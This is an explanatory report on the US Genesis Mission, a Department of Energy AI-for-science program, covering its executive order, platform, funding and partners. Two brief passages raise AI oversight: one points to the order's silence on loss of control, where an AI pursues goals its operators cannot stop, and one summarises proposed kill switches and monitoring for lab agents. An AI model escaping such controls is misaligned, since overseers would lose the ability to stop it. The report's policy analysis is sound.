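# The Genesis Mission: the Trump administration's AI-for-science program

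## What does the Genesis Mission order require, and how does it fit Trump's AI policy?

The Genesis Mission is a United States government program that aims to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363, which directs the Department of Energy (DOE) to connect its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and laboratories in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct how agencies use money that Congress has already provided but cannot provide more, and a later president can cancel it.

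DOE funds much of American physical science, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and runs 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne. The laboratories have equipment that few universities could afford, such as particle accelerators, X-ray sources and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Decades of experiments there have also given the department a great deal of scientific data that can be used to train AI models.

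Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for the mission within the Department of Energy. He put Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, in charge of it, according to the department's statement accompanying the order, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Gil had spent 22 years at IBM, where he rose to head the research division (Power Magazine, *The Genesis Mission*). He was still leading the mission a year later, when Zhang interviewed him for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, is the responsible official at the White House. His job is to bring in other agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (White House, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, 2025).

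The order splits authority between DOE and the White House, which has let both claim the lead. Wright implements the mission "within DOE", while Kratsios provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. DOE's launch statement described an effort "led by the Department of Energy". By July 2026, the White House was describing the mission as "led by the White House" and "a whole-of-government initiative" with contributions from more than 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). DOE still builds the platform that the other agencies share.

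### The order, section by section

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order as published in the Federal Register, has seven sections. Section 1 gives the purpose and section 2 the chain of command. Section 3 contains most of the substance and sets out what the platform must provide. The platform must have computing power, both in DOE's own supercomputers and in secure commercial clouds, to train large models and run simulations. It must offer AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps) and software for prediction, simulation and design. It must also offer foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, for particular scientific fields. Users must have secure access to federal, proprietary, open and synthetic (computer-generated) datasets. The platform must also include laboratory and factory equipment that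 can run experiments with little or no human handling.

These parts are supposed to work as a cycle. For example, an AI model might propose a new alloy, a robotic laboratory would make and measure it, and the measurements would go back to the model before its next proposal. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the order calls this a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform".

The order attaches a timetable to this work, counted from the day of signing:

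| Date | Days after signing | Duty of the Secretary of Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | 60 | Send Kratsios a list of at least 20 science and technology challenges of national importance |
| 22 February 2026 | 90 | Identify the computing, storage and networking available from government and industry |
| 24 March 2026 | 120 | Identify the first data and models for the mission, and plan how to add datasets from other agencies, universities and companies |
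| 22 July 2026 | 240 | Review which laboratories have robotic facilities capable of AI-directed experiments and manufacturing |
| 21 August 2026 | 270 | Seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026, then yearly | 1 year | Report to the president |

Most of these deadlines are for documents. Only the August one is for a working system, and the Secretary is required merely to "seek to demonstrate" an "initial operating capability." That term comes from military procurement, where it means the first usable version of a weapon or system. The order doesn't define it or set a minimum number of users, models or laboratories, so a narrow demonstration on a single problem could satisfy the text.

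Section 4 requires the Secretary's list of challenges to cover advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Kratsios then has 30 days to review the list and expand it with proposals from other agencies. DOE published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026 in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). This was after the 60-day deadline, which applied to sending Kratsios the list, not publishing it. Once the list is expanded, participating agencies "shall use the Platform" for research on its challenges, within the limits of law and budget, and the Secretary must update the list every year.

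Under section 5, Kratsios convenes the agencies to share data, avoid duplicate work, set up joint funding competitions, and create fellowships that place trainees at the national laboratories. The section also requires DOE to write standard agreements for sharing data and models with outside partners, and to settle who owns an invention that comes out of an AI-directed experiment. Kratsios must also look for opportunities to work with other countries. By the spring of 2026, the United States had formed a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, which Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* called a major milestone for the program.

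Under Section 6, the annual report must cover the state of the platform, how far the laboratories have connected to it, who uses it, what partnerships have produced, and research outcomes, "including measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". The report goes to the president through Kratsios and the White House budget office. The order doesn't require DOE to publish it or send it to Congress, so outsiders may have no official account to check the department's announcements against.

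### What the text leaves out

The order provides no money. Six of its provisions, including the August demonstration, the agencies' use of the platform and the joint funding competitions, are "subject to available appropriations", meaning funds that Congress has approved by law. Section 7 applies the same limit to the whole order. In the Axios interview, Gil said that for the mission to last, Congress must appropriate more for research and lawmakers of both parties must write the mission into law.

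The order also omits the mission's best-known goal, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade." McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, published the day after the signing, attributed that goal to the Department of Energy (DOE) press release announcing the launch. In the order itself, Trump refers to "dramatic acceleration" and to multiplying the return on public research spending, but gives no figure or date. DOE is therefore free to redefine the target, and the annual report need not measure progress toward it.

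The order covers security in far more detail than safety. The platform must meet federal rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside partners must comply with export controls, and DOE must apply "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" to anyone who seeks access. These measures protect the platform from espionage, theft and careless partners. The order does not require anyone to test the models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a user design a pathogen. It also does not address loss of control, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and that they cannot stop it.

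That omission matters because the priority fields include biotechnology and the platform must support "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation". The order is only five printed pages and leaves most details to the agencies. DOE has long experience with hazardous research and could add such tests under its general duty to secure the platform. But four months before the order, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, and the order did not make this a requirement for the Genesis platform.

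### A building program inside a deregulatory policy

Trump's AI policy assumes that the United States is in a global race for AI and must win it. He first set out the policy three days into his second term, in Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025. The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed agencies to undo Biden administration measures that hindered this goal. The Action Plan followed in July. A House Republican Policy Committee memo summarizes the plan's aims as faster innovation, more American infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security.

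The plan opens with recommendations to reduce "red tape and onerous regulation", but it also calls for government action in two areas relevant to Genesis. It recommends public investment in AI-enabled science, including automated laboratories that researchers can operate remotely. It also treats high-quality scientific data as a national asset and asks the government to build the world's best collection of it. The Genesis order cites the plan's recommendation on investment, and its planned use of federal datasets closely follows the one on data.

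The order's opening lines place the Genesis Mission in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and call for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A few weeks later Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed against state AI laws. It starts from the same premise, that American leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains".

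Although the Genesis order creates a state-led building program, it largely fits Trump's looser approach to private AI because its duties fall on the Secretary of Energy, Kratsios and other agencies. Private developers face no new rules unless they choose to work with the mission, in which case they accept its conditions on access and security. The government is organizing laboratories, supercomputers and data it already owns, and inviting companies to join. The administration can therefore loosen the rules for private AI while expanding public AI, and regard both as ways to win the same race.

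Gil wants more from the state than deregulation. He told Axios that Washington should be "much more proactive" about AI, and Axios describes his approach as an attempt to shape new technologies before a crisis arrives or a competitor gets ahead. Critics told Axios that the administration's research goals are difficult to reconcile with its cuts to federal science agencies. Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubted that the United States could strengthen its scientific lead without reversing a four-decade decline in public research spending. This objection is stronger than the charge of ideological inconsistency, because a platform is less useful with fewer scientists to use it.

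The founding documents are vague about who the race is against. The order never mentions China or any other rival. DOE's launch statement includes the goal of reducing "dependence on foreign adversaries", and Brandon Williams, who heads the agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, promises in it an "unmatched strategic edge over our adversaries". Axios names China as the kind of competitor Gil hopes to forestall. The Action Plan is more direct than the founding documents and recommends countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Few readers in Washington would have needed to be told which country was meant, since China is the only other one with AI developers near the frontier.

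By mid-2026 the administration had begun to describe AI as a danger as well as an advantage. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and "an emerging attack vector". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) still lists American leadership in AI innovation among the order's purposes.

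### Quantum computing moves closer to the center

Quantum technology is one of the six fields in the order, and DOE promised in its launch statement to connect "next-generation quantum systems" to the platform. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles and could solve certain problems, for instance in chemistry, that ordinary computers cannot. Current ones make too many errors to do so reliably.

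On 22 June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14413 on quantum technology. The order, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (White House, 2026), opens with much the same case for quantum technology that the Genesis order makes for AI, that it will bring innovation, economic growth and stronger national security. Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that in October DOE announced two efforts together, a new round of Genesis awards and a push toward fault-tolerant quantum computers, which keep working correctly when errors occur. Gil had already told Axios that he wanted to see such a machine within the next few years.

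### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

DOE's Genesis pages now make little mention of artificial intelligence. They describe a mission to "harness Super Intelligence (SI)" and warn of a "global SI race". The new name came from Trump, who announced it on 22 September 2026, the day of a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, according to *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026). He complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a subsequent online poll of the president's followers, 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

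Trump signed the order rebranding AI as "super intelligence" on 29 September, after a White House meeting with technology executives, who signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Agencies must use "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a legal analysis published the next day, the order applies the existing statutory definition of AI to the new term and leaves older regulations and contracts unchanged. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose wording for a legal definition to Congress.

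The Department of Energy (DOE) switched from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" (SI) in its press releases between July and October 2026. On 22 July, DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) referred to "AI-Driven Scientific Discovery". On 8 October, nine days after the order, DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) used the new term in its title. The department appears to have changed little besides the term. DOE's *What is Super Intelligence?* defines SI as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and traces the department's work on its foundations back to the 1960s.

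This usage is easy to misunderstand, because AI researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. DOE uses "SI for science" to mean the models, agents and simulations it was calling AI in the summer. The administration kept the language of a race when it changed terms. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, which lists Genesis as the nation's flagship program of SI for science, has the headline "America is in a race for Super Intelligence."

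The renaming order came five days before Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force, on 4 October, so the new name did not originate with the force. Both names use the president's preferred term, but DOE's main Genesis page does not mention the force, and the mission's leadership did not change when Trump announced it.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, although Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy". Trump defended the term again on 4 December, but said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and required some care.

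## What is the platform, and what was working after a year?

The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes the American Science and Security Platform in the present tense, as if the "single, coordinated SI-driven discovery system" already existed. But slides from Idaho National Laboratory, which is helping to build the platform, describe what it will be "once complete". By December 2026, several parts worked and a few hundred research teams could apply to use them, but the department had not shown all the parts running together as a closed loop.

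Staff from the 17 laboratories do the work in five teams, according to the Department of Energy. The teams cover infrastructure, data, models, the national challenges, and partnerships with companies and universities.

### Supercomputers

Before the mission began, DOE's supercomputers included Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The Idaho slides list the department's total computing capacity as more than four sextillion (4 × 10²¹) calculations per second, using about 230 megawatts of power. That total counts low-precision arithmetic, which is adequate for training AI models but not precise enough for many physics simulations. The slides don't break down the total by machine, so it may include machines that were not yet running.

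The mission's first new supercomputer is Lux, at Oak Ridge. In November 2026 it entered the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place. Lux uses processors from the chip company AMD and is the first of two machines that AMD is developing with DOE, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). The Top500 test uses high-precision arithmetic, so the ranking is a poor guide to how well Lux runs AI.

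The second AMD machine, Discovery, is the planned successor to Frontier. Oak Ridge lists it among the "core systems powering the Genesis Mission", but when DOE announced the machine in October 2025, it did not expect delivery until 2028.

DOE announced two Nvidia machines for Argonne in the same month. Equinox, due in the first half of 2026, was to have 10,000 Blackwell chips, and Solstice was to have 100,000. Neither appears to have been in service by the mission's first anniversary. *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the department's 24 November fact sheet summarizing the year, credits the mission with deploying "its first SI supercomputer", meaning Lux.

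### The American Science Cloud

The American Science Cloud (AmSC) connects the other parts. A researcher might need X-ray data from one laboratory, a simulation code from another and computing time at a third, each with its own accounts and rules. AmSC is supposed to offer all three through one system. Gil described the larger idea to Zhang as an "Internet of Science".

Oak Ridge leads the project under Georgia Tourassi, the laboratory's head of computing. Her deputy is Inder Monga, who runs ESnet, the network that carries data between DOE laboratories, according to ESnet's *How the Genesis Mission’s American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026).

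In May 2026 AmSC was a set of basic services for insiders. Childers (2026), in *Intro to AmSC for HEP*, a talk for high-energy physicists, listed what was then available:

- a central register for DOE's datasets, and tools for moving large files
- a way to submit jobs remotely to the supercomputing centers at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley
- a Model Access Gateway, through which users could reach AI models from private companies

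Only people at DOE laboratories could log in, but these services meet real needs. Lee reports that scientists at the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in Berkeley, have long struggled to transfer files between their instruments and computing clusters. They now also need a shared data catalog and model store.

Access widened after DOE chose its first research teams in July. According to the American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only teams with short-term Genesis awards and the project's approval to use the gateway can get accounts. Teams can also request support and download ready-made agent skills through DOE's *Request Resources* portal.

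Other parts were unfinished. The American Science Cloud team still writes on its website about what the platform will do "once deployed", and says scientists are using "early prototypes". Its catalog entry for the software that runs trained models for users, *AmSC Inference Engine*, is a placeholder with the status "TBD". These pages are undated and may not reflect the latest engineering work.

### Data and models

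DOE's data may take longer to prepare than its computers. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Wilkinson (2026) quotes Gil as saying that existing datasets still need "a huge amount of effort" to become "AI-ready".

Scientists collected much of this data for individual experiments and knew what every column meant. Before a model can learn from it, someone has to recover the units, instrument settings and sample descriptions, correct errors, convert the files to a common format and decide who may see them. Some of the older nuclear records need scanning first. A faster supercomputer doesn't help with most of this work, and a model trained on badly described data will give poor answers on any machine.

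The platform's models include commercial ones, available through the gateway, and scientific foundation models that DOE is developing through ModCon, the Transformational AI Models Consortium. Argonne leads ModCon, which funds shared work on data and models, as well as "seed" teams that start early in particular fields, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus*. In August 2026, DOE also asked researchers and companies for advice on building open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*).

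AmSC and ModCon both received money from a $320 million package that DOE announced in December 2025. The package also funded robotics and foundational AI research. Some of this work would probably have happened without Genesis. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that the awards seemed to mix new efforts with AI programs already planned, and that DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024.

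### Agents and robotic laboratories

AI agents are supposed to carry a problem from one part of the platform to the next. In the intended sequence, shown in training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a knowledge agent gathers what is already known, a hypothesis agent suggests an explanation or a design, and other agents set up simulations and plan experiments. A "self-driving lab agent" then operates the equipment, and an analysis agent interprets the results.

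The slides also include recommendations from a working meeting of the people building these agents, who proposed four levels of autonomy, each with stricter controls than the last. An agent that searches the literature needs little more than activity logs, a spending cap and a list of permitted tools. One that operates instruments or other physical systems should follow a fixed protocol with minimal permissions, independent monitoring and a kill switch. Builders should grant an agent more autonomy only as evidence of its reliability accumulates.

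These controls partly fill the gap that the order leaves on safety, but they are advice from engineers, and DOE has not made them binding on every team. They cover agents that malfunction or exceed their permissions, but not users who ask a capable model for help with something dangerous.

The same engineers call memory "the most urgent platform need". For one experiment to inform the next, an agent has to remember what happened in earlier runs and where each fact came from. Otherwise a person must carry the lessons over, so the loop is only partly closed.

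Robotic laboratories are the layer with the least public evidence of progress. "AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories" is one of the research topics in DOE's 2026 funding competition, so the department still treats them as an unsolved problem. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is assembling a "pit crew" of specialists in autonomous experiments, according to GovCIO's *Federal AI Enters a Storming Phase Under the Genesis Mission*. In December 2025, Gil said DOE had already built some workflows in which supercomputers conduct and refine experiments without human direction, AIP reported. The mission was then less than a month old, so it started with those workflows rather than producing them.

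### Prometheus: one problem through the loop

Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory, is the best-documented attempt to take a single problem through the whole platform. Its goal is to halve both the time it takes to deploy a nuclear reactor and the cost of operating one. It began as a ModCon seed team. On 22 July 2026, DOE selected it for $60 million over three years, subject to appropriations, the largest Genesis research award (Idaho National Laboratory, *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy*, 2026). This award is separate from Microsoft's own $60 million commitment (Larson, *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, 2026).

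The project has 32 partners, including four national laboratories, four universities and reactor companies such as TerraPower and X-energy. The table shows the steps they plan for a reactor design, in order.

| Step | What Prometheus is meant to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gather knowledge | Turn decades of DOE nuclear data into a searchable knowledge base | The data exist; preparing them is one of the project's five workstreams |
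| Propose | Use AI to generate and check reactor designs | In development |
| Simulate | Run the designs through established nuclear codes | The codes exist; a project to speed them up on Nvidia chips began in February 2026 |
| Test | Compare digital twins (computer models of particular machines) with data from real reactors | One small research reactor is available; another, MARVEL, was not yet operating in February 2026 |
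| License and build | Draft traceable documents for regulators; plan manufacturing and construction | In development |
| Operate | Watch a running reactor, detect anomalies and recommend actions to human operators | In development |

According to Idaho's project page, the team has built and validated a prototype. The page doesn't specify which of these steps the prototype covers or include test results. The team aims to have the production version on the Genesis platform by March 2027.

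The closed loop is also more limited for nuclear reactors. A robotic laboratory can make and measure a new alloy in about a day, then try again, but nobody can build and learn from a power plant that quickly. Prometheus can cycle quickly between design and simulation, with checks against existing research reactors. Building and operating a reactor will still take years, and people will approve each stage. The earliest savings are therefore likely to come from engineering and paperwork.

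In its February announcement, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) said the project aims to make the schedule at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than 50%. The team promises to measure each claimed advantage against a baseline recorded before the AI was used, and to publish its benchmarks at every major milestone so that outsiders can reproduce the results. If it keeps that promise, Prometheus will be much easier to judge than the mission as a whole.

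### The challenges

The nuclear goal is one of the 26 challenges that DOE published in February. The list began in late 2024, under the Biden administration, when DOE offices submitted 134 ideas for "AI Lighthouse" challenges, according to the Argonne slides. Reviewers cut these to 33, then merged overlapping ones to reach 26.

The challenges range from industrial problems to basic physics. One is to find ways to plan and run the electricity grid as demand grows, and another is to secure supplies of critical minerals. A third, "Quarks to the Cosmos", is to develop a more unified account of physics at the smallest and largest scales. Others cover fusion energy, biotechnology, microchips and the discovery of quantum algorithms.

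Some of the projects have numerical targets for simulation speed or data volume. GridFM 2.0, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. A team at the University of California San Diego plans to make a database of RNA structures five times larger, so that models trained on it can help engineer hardier crops. A grid operator would still need to show that the extra simulations led to better decisions, whereas halving deployment time, the Prometheus target, would be a benefit in itself.

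Gil announced in July that the list of challenges would grow to 33. Several of the new or restructured challenges concern national security, and about half of those deal with deterrence, nonproliferation and detecting nuclear threats, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

### The research competition

In March 2026 DOE invited teams to compete for $293 million across 21 topics drawn from the challenges. It received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, which it says is twice the response to any comparable DOE competition.

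Phase I awards give small teams nine months to show that an idea works. Phase II awards give teams of 15 to 25 people $6 million to $15 million each over three years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications*. Prometheus received $60 million, four times the advertised maximum.

Applicants had to show an "AI Advantage", DOE's term for a concrete research workflow in which AI could do something traditional methods could not. According to the Argonne slides, a proposal to "Apply ChatGPT to our data" would not win, and neither would one that offered high accuracy on a generic benchmark but no scientific outcome. The slides also warn against grand promises with no quantitative baseline. These requirements are sensible, and they should leave DOE with before-and-after measurements from many of the projects.

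DOE selected 278 projects on 22 July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) put the total allocation at $250 million. If Prometheus was the only Phase II project in that total, the other 277 received an average of about $690,000.

On 8 October DOE added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I awards. The larger projects include a digital twin of SPARC, the fusion device that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, and an effort led by Fermilab to design microchips that survive extreme cold and radiation. Together with the July figure, the awards come to about $409 million, above the $293 million DOE first offered.

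The Department of Energy gives the total number of selected projects as 297, but the July and October selections add up to 296, and the department doesn't explain the difference. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to treat the total as approximate. More importantly, the department said in its July announcement that selection opens negotiations and does not commit it to fund a project.

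### The August deadline

DOE had until 21 August 2026 to seek to demonstrate the platform's initial operating capability. In February, Gil said the teams were on schedule and would present a "minimum viable product" that year (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026).

After several delays, the Department of Energy played a video of the platform at its summit in Washington on 22 July. The video showed a user choosing an AI model, generating an access key and starting work without going through procurement. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, said, "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today." Tourassi said her team had concentrated on single sign-on, which lets people from different institutions each log in with one identity, and that this had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one.

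Some in the audience were disappointed that the demonstration was a recording, FedScoop reported. A recording can show what the software looks like, but outsiders can't use it to test how the system handles an unfamiliar problem or how often it fails. The order also requires the demonstration to be connected to a particular challenge, and FedScoop's account doesn't connect it to one.

DOE does not appear to have announced publicly that it met the August deadline. Its main Genesis page, updated four weeks later, featured news about quantum computing, open models and partner commitments, but nothing about an initial operating capability. The Prometheus prototype could qualify, since it addresses one of the challenges, but there is no sign that DOE has presented it that way. DOE may still have complied, since a private demonstration to officials would have satisfied the order.

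The first annual report to the president was due on 24 November. DOE released its fact sheet that day, but the fact sheet lists achievements and does not provide the evaluation the order describes. It is unclear whether the report is or will become public.

### Results so far

The fact sheet's summary of the year lists projects, institutions, partner commitments, challenges and one supercomputer. These suggest that DOE can organize people and equipment quickly, but none is a scientific finding. The research examples that follow are in the future tense, describing what Prometheus and GridFM "will" do.

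The strongest claim to a physical result comes from the weapons side of the department. In June the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that its engineers designed with AI and supercomputers and made with 3D printing. The agency says this combination made the path from design to flight testing much shorter and lowered the cost. But 3D printing and conventional simulation can save time on their own, so it isn't clear how much AI contributed. One proof of concept also can't show whether the method will work as well on the next vehicle.

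It is too early to expect results from the research teams. A nine-month project that began soon after the July selections would finish around the spring of 2027, about when Prometheus is due to put its production system on the platform.

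## Who pays, and what do the partner companies supply?

The Department of Energy pays for the Genesis research awards from its own budget. Companies mostly contribute computing time, access to AI models and staff time. By November 2026 they had pledged $2.5 billion worth of such support, while Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget for the mission.

### The first 24 partners

The Department of Energy (DOE) announced its first group of partners on 18 December 2025, less than a month after Trump signed the order. The table sorts the 24 organizations in DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) by main contribution, although several fit more than one row. Google, for example, also sells cloud computing and designs its own chips.

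| Main contribution | Organizations |
|---|---|
| AI models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Chips | AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel, Nvidia |
| Cloud services and computing equipment | Amazon Web Services, Armada, CoreWeave, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle |
| AI for scientific research and engineering | Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus, Radical AI |
| Data analysis, consulting and prize competitions | Accenture, DrivenData, Palantir, XPRIZE |

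Project Prometheus is a start-up led by the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. It is separate from the Idaho reactor project called Prometheus.

FedScoop reported that the agreements are memorandums of understanding. Such memorandums record what the parties hope to do together and normally don't oblige them to pay for or deliver anything. DOE described the signatories only as "interested in collaborating".

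The companies also worded their commitments carefully. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a "multi-year partnership" but wrote that it "seeks to provide" DOE researchers with Claude and a team of engineers. The engineers could build agents for the department's priority problems and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Anthropic described the next stage as "potential future arrangements". It had already deployed Claude at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and worked with the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, on a tool for detecting nuclear risks.

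### Anthropic drops off the list

Anthropic is the only signatory whose place in the mission is in doubt. In late February 2026 it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. According to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*, the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to employ weapons without human involvement. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that Trump then told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

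An NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. By early June, DOE's public list of more than 60 Genesis partners included all of the original 24 signatories except Anthropic, with no reason listed for the omission. Trump's instruction is the obvious explanation. Anthropic's announcement of the partnership was still online at the end of October, so neither side seems to have declared the agreement over.

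### The consortium

The Department of Energy (DOE) gathers much of its outside support through the Genesis Mission Consortium. RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, administers the consortium through TechWerx, an intermediary it operates for DOE, according to the department. Members meet in working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics, where they are supposed to find joint projects.

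On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that consortium members had committed more than $800 million. The consortium then had 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, along with the 17 national laboratories and five NNSA sites. The department opened it to universities that month, and Gil told Wilkinson that it had about 70 participating organizations by late November. Some of the growth may therefore have come from universities, which bring researchers but probably have little computing power to donate.

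Wilkinson also reported that industry had committed a combined $2.5 billion to the mission. The July figure covered the consortium and the November one covered the whole initiative, so commitments did not necessarily triple in four months. Both totals are promises, and in the presentation *Genesis Mission*, Myshatyn (2026) said that members "intend to contribute" computing power, AI tokens and expertise.

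### What is $40 million in tokens worth?

The July total included some direct funding, but DOE didn't publish how much. The rest was in-kind support, such as cloud credits, access to models and scientists' time. DOE called the figures "reported commitments by consortium members", which suggests that each member set the value of its own contribution. The announcement doesn't explain how.

Google committed $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the number used. Cloud credits are a prepaid allowance for computing and storage.

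There are at least three ways to value such a gift: at list price, at what it costs Google to supply the service, or at what DOE would otherwise have spent. Suppose that a dollar of tokens at list price costs Google 40 cents to provide, and that DOE could have negotiated a price of 70 cents. A gift worth $40 million at list price would then be worth $16 million by Google's cost and $28 million by what DOE would have spent. The 40 and 70 cents are invented, but list price and cost differ for any product that sells for more than it costs to make. A total is hard to interpret if it adds figures from companies that used different methods.

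If token prices fall over time, a pledge fixed in dollars buys more tokens, while a pledge of a fixed number of tokens is worth less. Credits that researchers never use cost the donor almost nothing. The amount of computing and model use that research teams actually received would measure industry's contribution better than the pledges do.

Google's $40 million and Microsoft's separate $60 million commitment total $100 million. If DOE's July figure includes both, they account for about an eighth of it.

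### The terms, and what companies gain

The order leaves DOE to set most of the terms for partners. The department must write rules on licensing, trade secrets, how partners may commercialize results and who owns inventions. Companies that use government data, models or computers must meet common standards for cybersecurity and data handling, and their staff must pass DOE's vetting.

The order names one existing kind of contract as a model, the cooperative research and development agreement. Under federal law, a laboratory can use one to share staff, equipment and inventions with a company, but not to pay the company. The two sides negotiate the rights to whatever they invent. A company could therefore gain a valuable license from a Genesis project without receiving a federal grant.

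AI developers also gain demanding users. Anthropic wrote that it would apply what it learned from working with DOE to its tools. A spokesperson told FedScoop that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, met DOE officials because the company wanted more national laboratory researchers to use its models. Scientists who build their methods around one company's model may keep paying for it after the free credits run out. Chip makers have a more direct interest because DOE is a large buyer of supercomputers.

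Companies also take part in the funded research. AIP counted 157 companies and 142 universities in the 278 projects that DOE selected in July. But companies lead few of those projects, so most of them have supporting roles.

*The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, an analysis by the London think tank BISI, predicted that the government and major private suppliers would come to depend on each other. It also saw a realistic possibility that smaller research institutions would get unequal access. DOE has come closest to addressing unequal access by opening the consortium to universities and offering hundreds of small awards. These steps help the institutions that join or win awards, but do little for a small college whose scientists can't get an account on the platform.

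The Anthropic dispute showed that dependence on a supplier can also cause trouble when the government ends the relationship. A laboratory that had connected its instruments to Claude would have had to rebuild that setup around another model. DOE has some protection because its gateway is designed to offer models from several companies, and the department is looking into open-weight models it could run itself. That protection will be only partial if each research team still builds its work around a single supplier.

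### Pledges, requests and appropriations

Announcements about Genesis often list agency pledges, presidential requests to Congress, and appropriations together, but only appropriations provide money. An agency can pledge money it already has or money it hopes to get.

| Amount | What it refers to | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | First DOE projects, December 2025 | Awarded, largely to national laboratories |
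| $293 million | Research competition, March 2026 | DOE went on to select projects worth about $409 million |
| More than $5 billion | Commitments by federal agencies, July 2026 | Pledged; part depends on future budgets |
| $1.2 billion | White House request for DOE's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | Rejected by both chambers |
| About $467.8 million | Senate committee's ceiling for Genesis work, fiscal 2027 | Draft |

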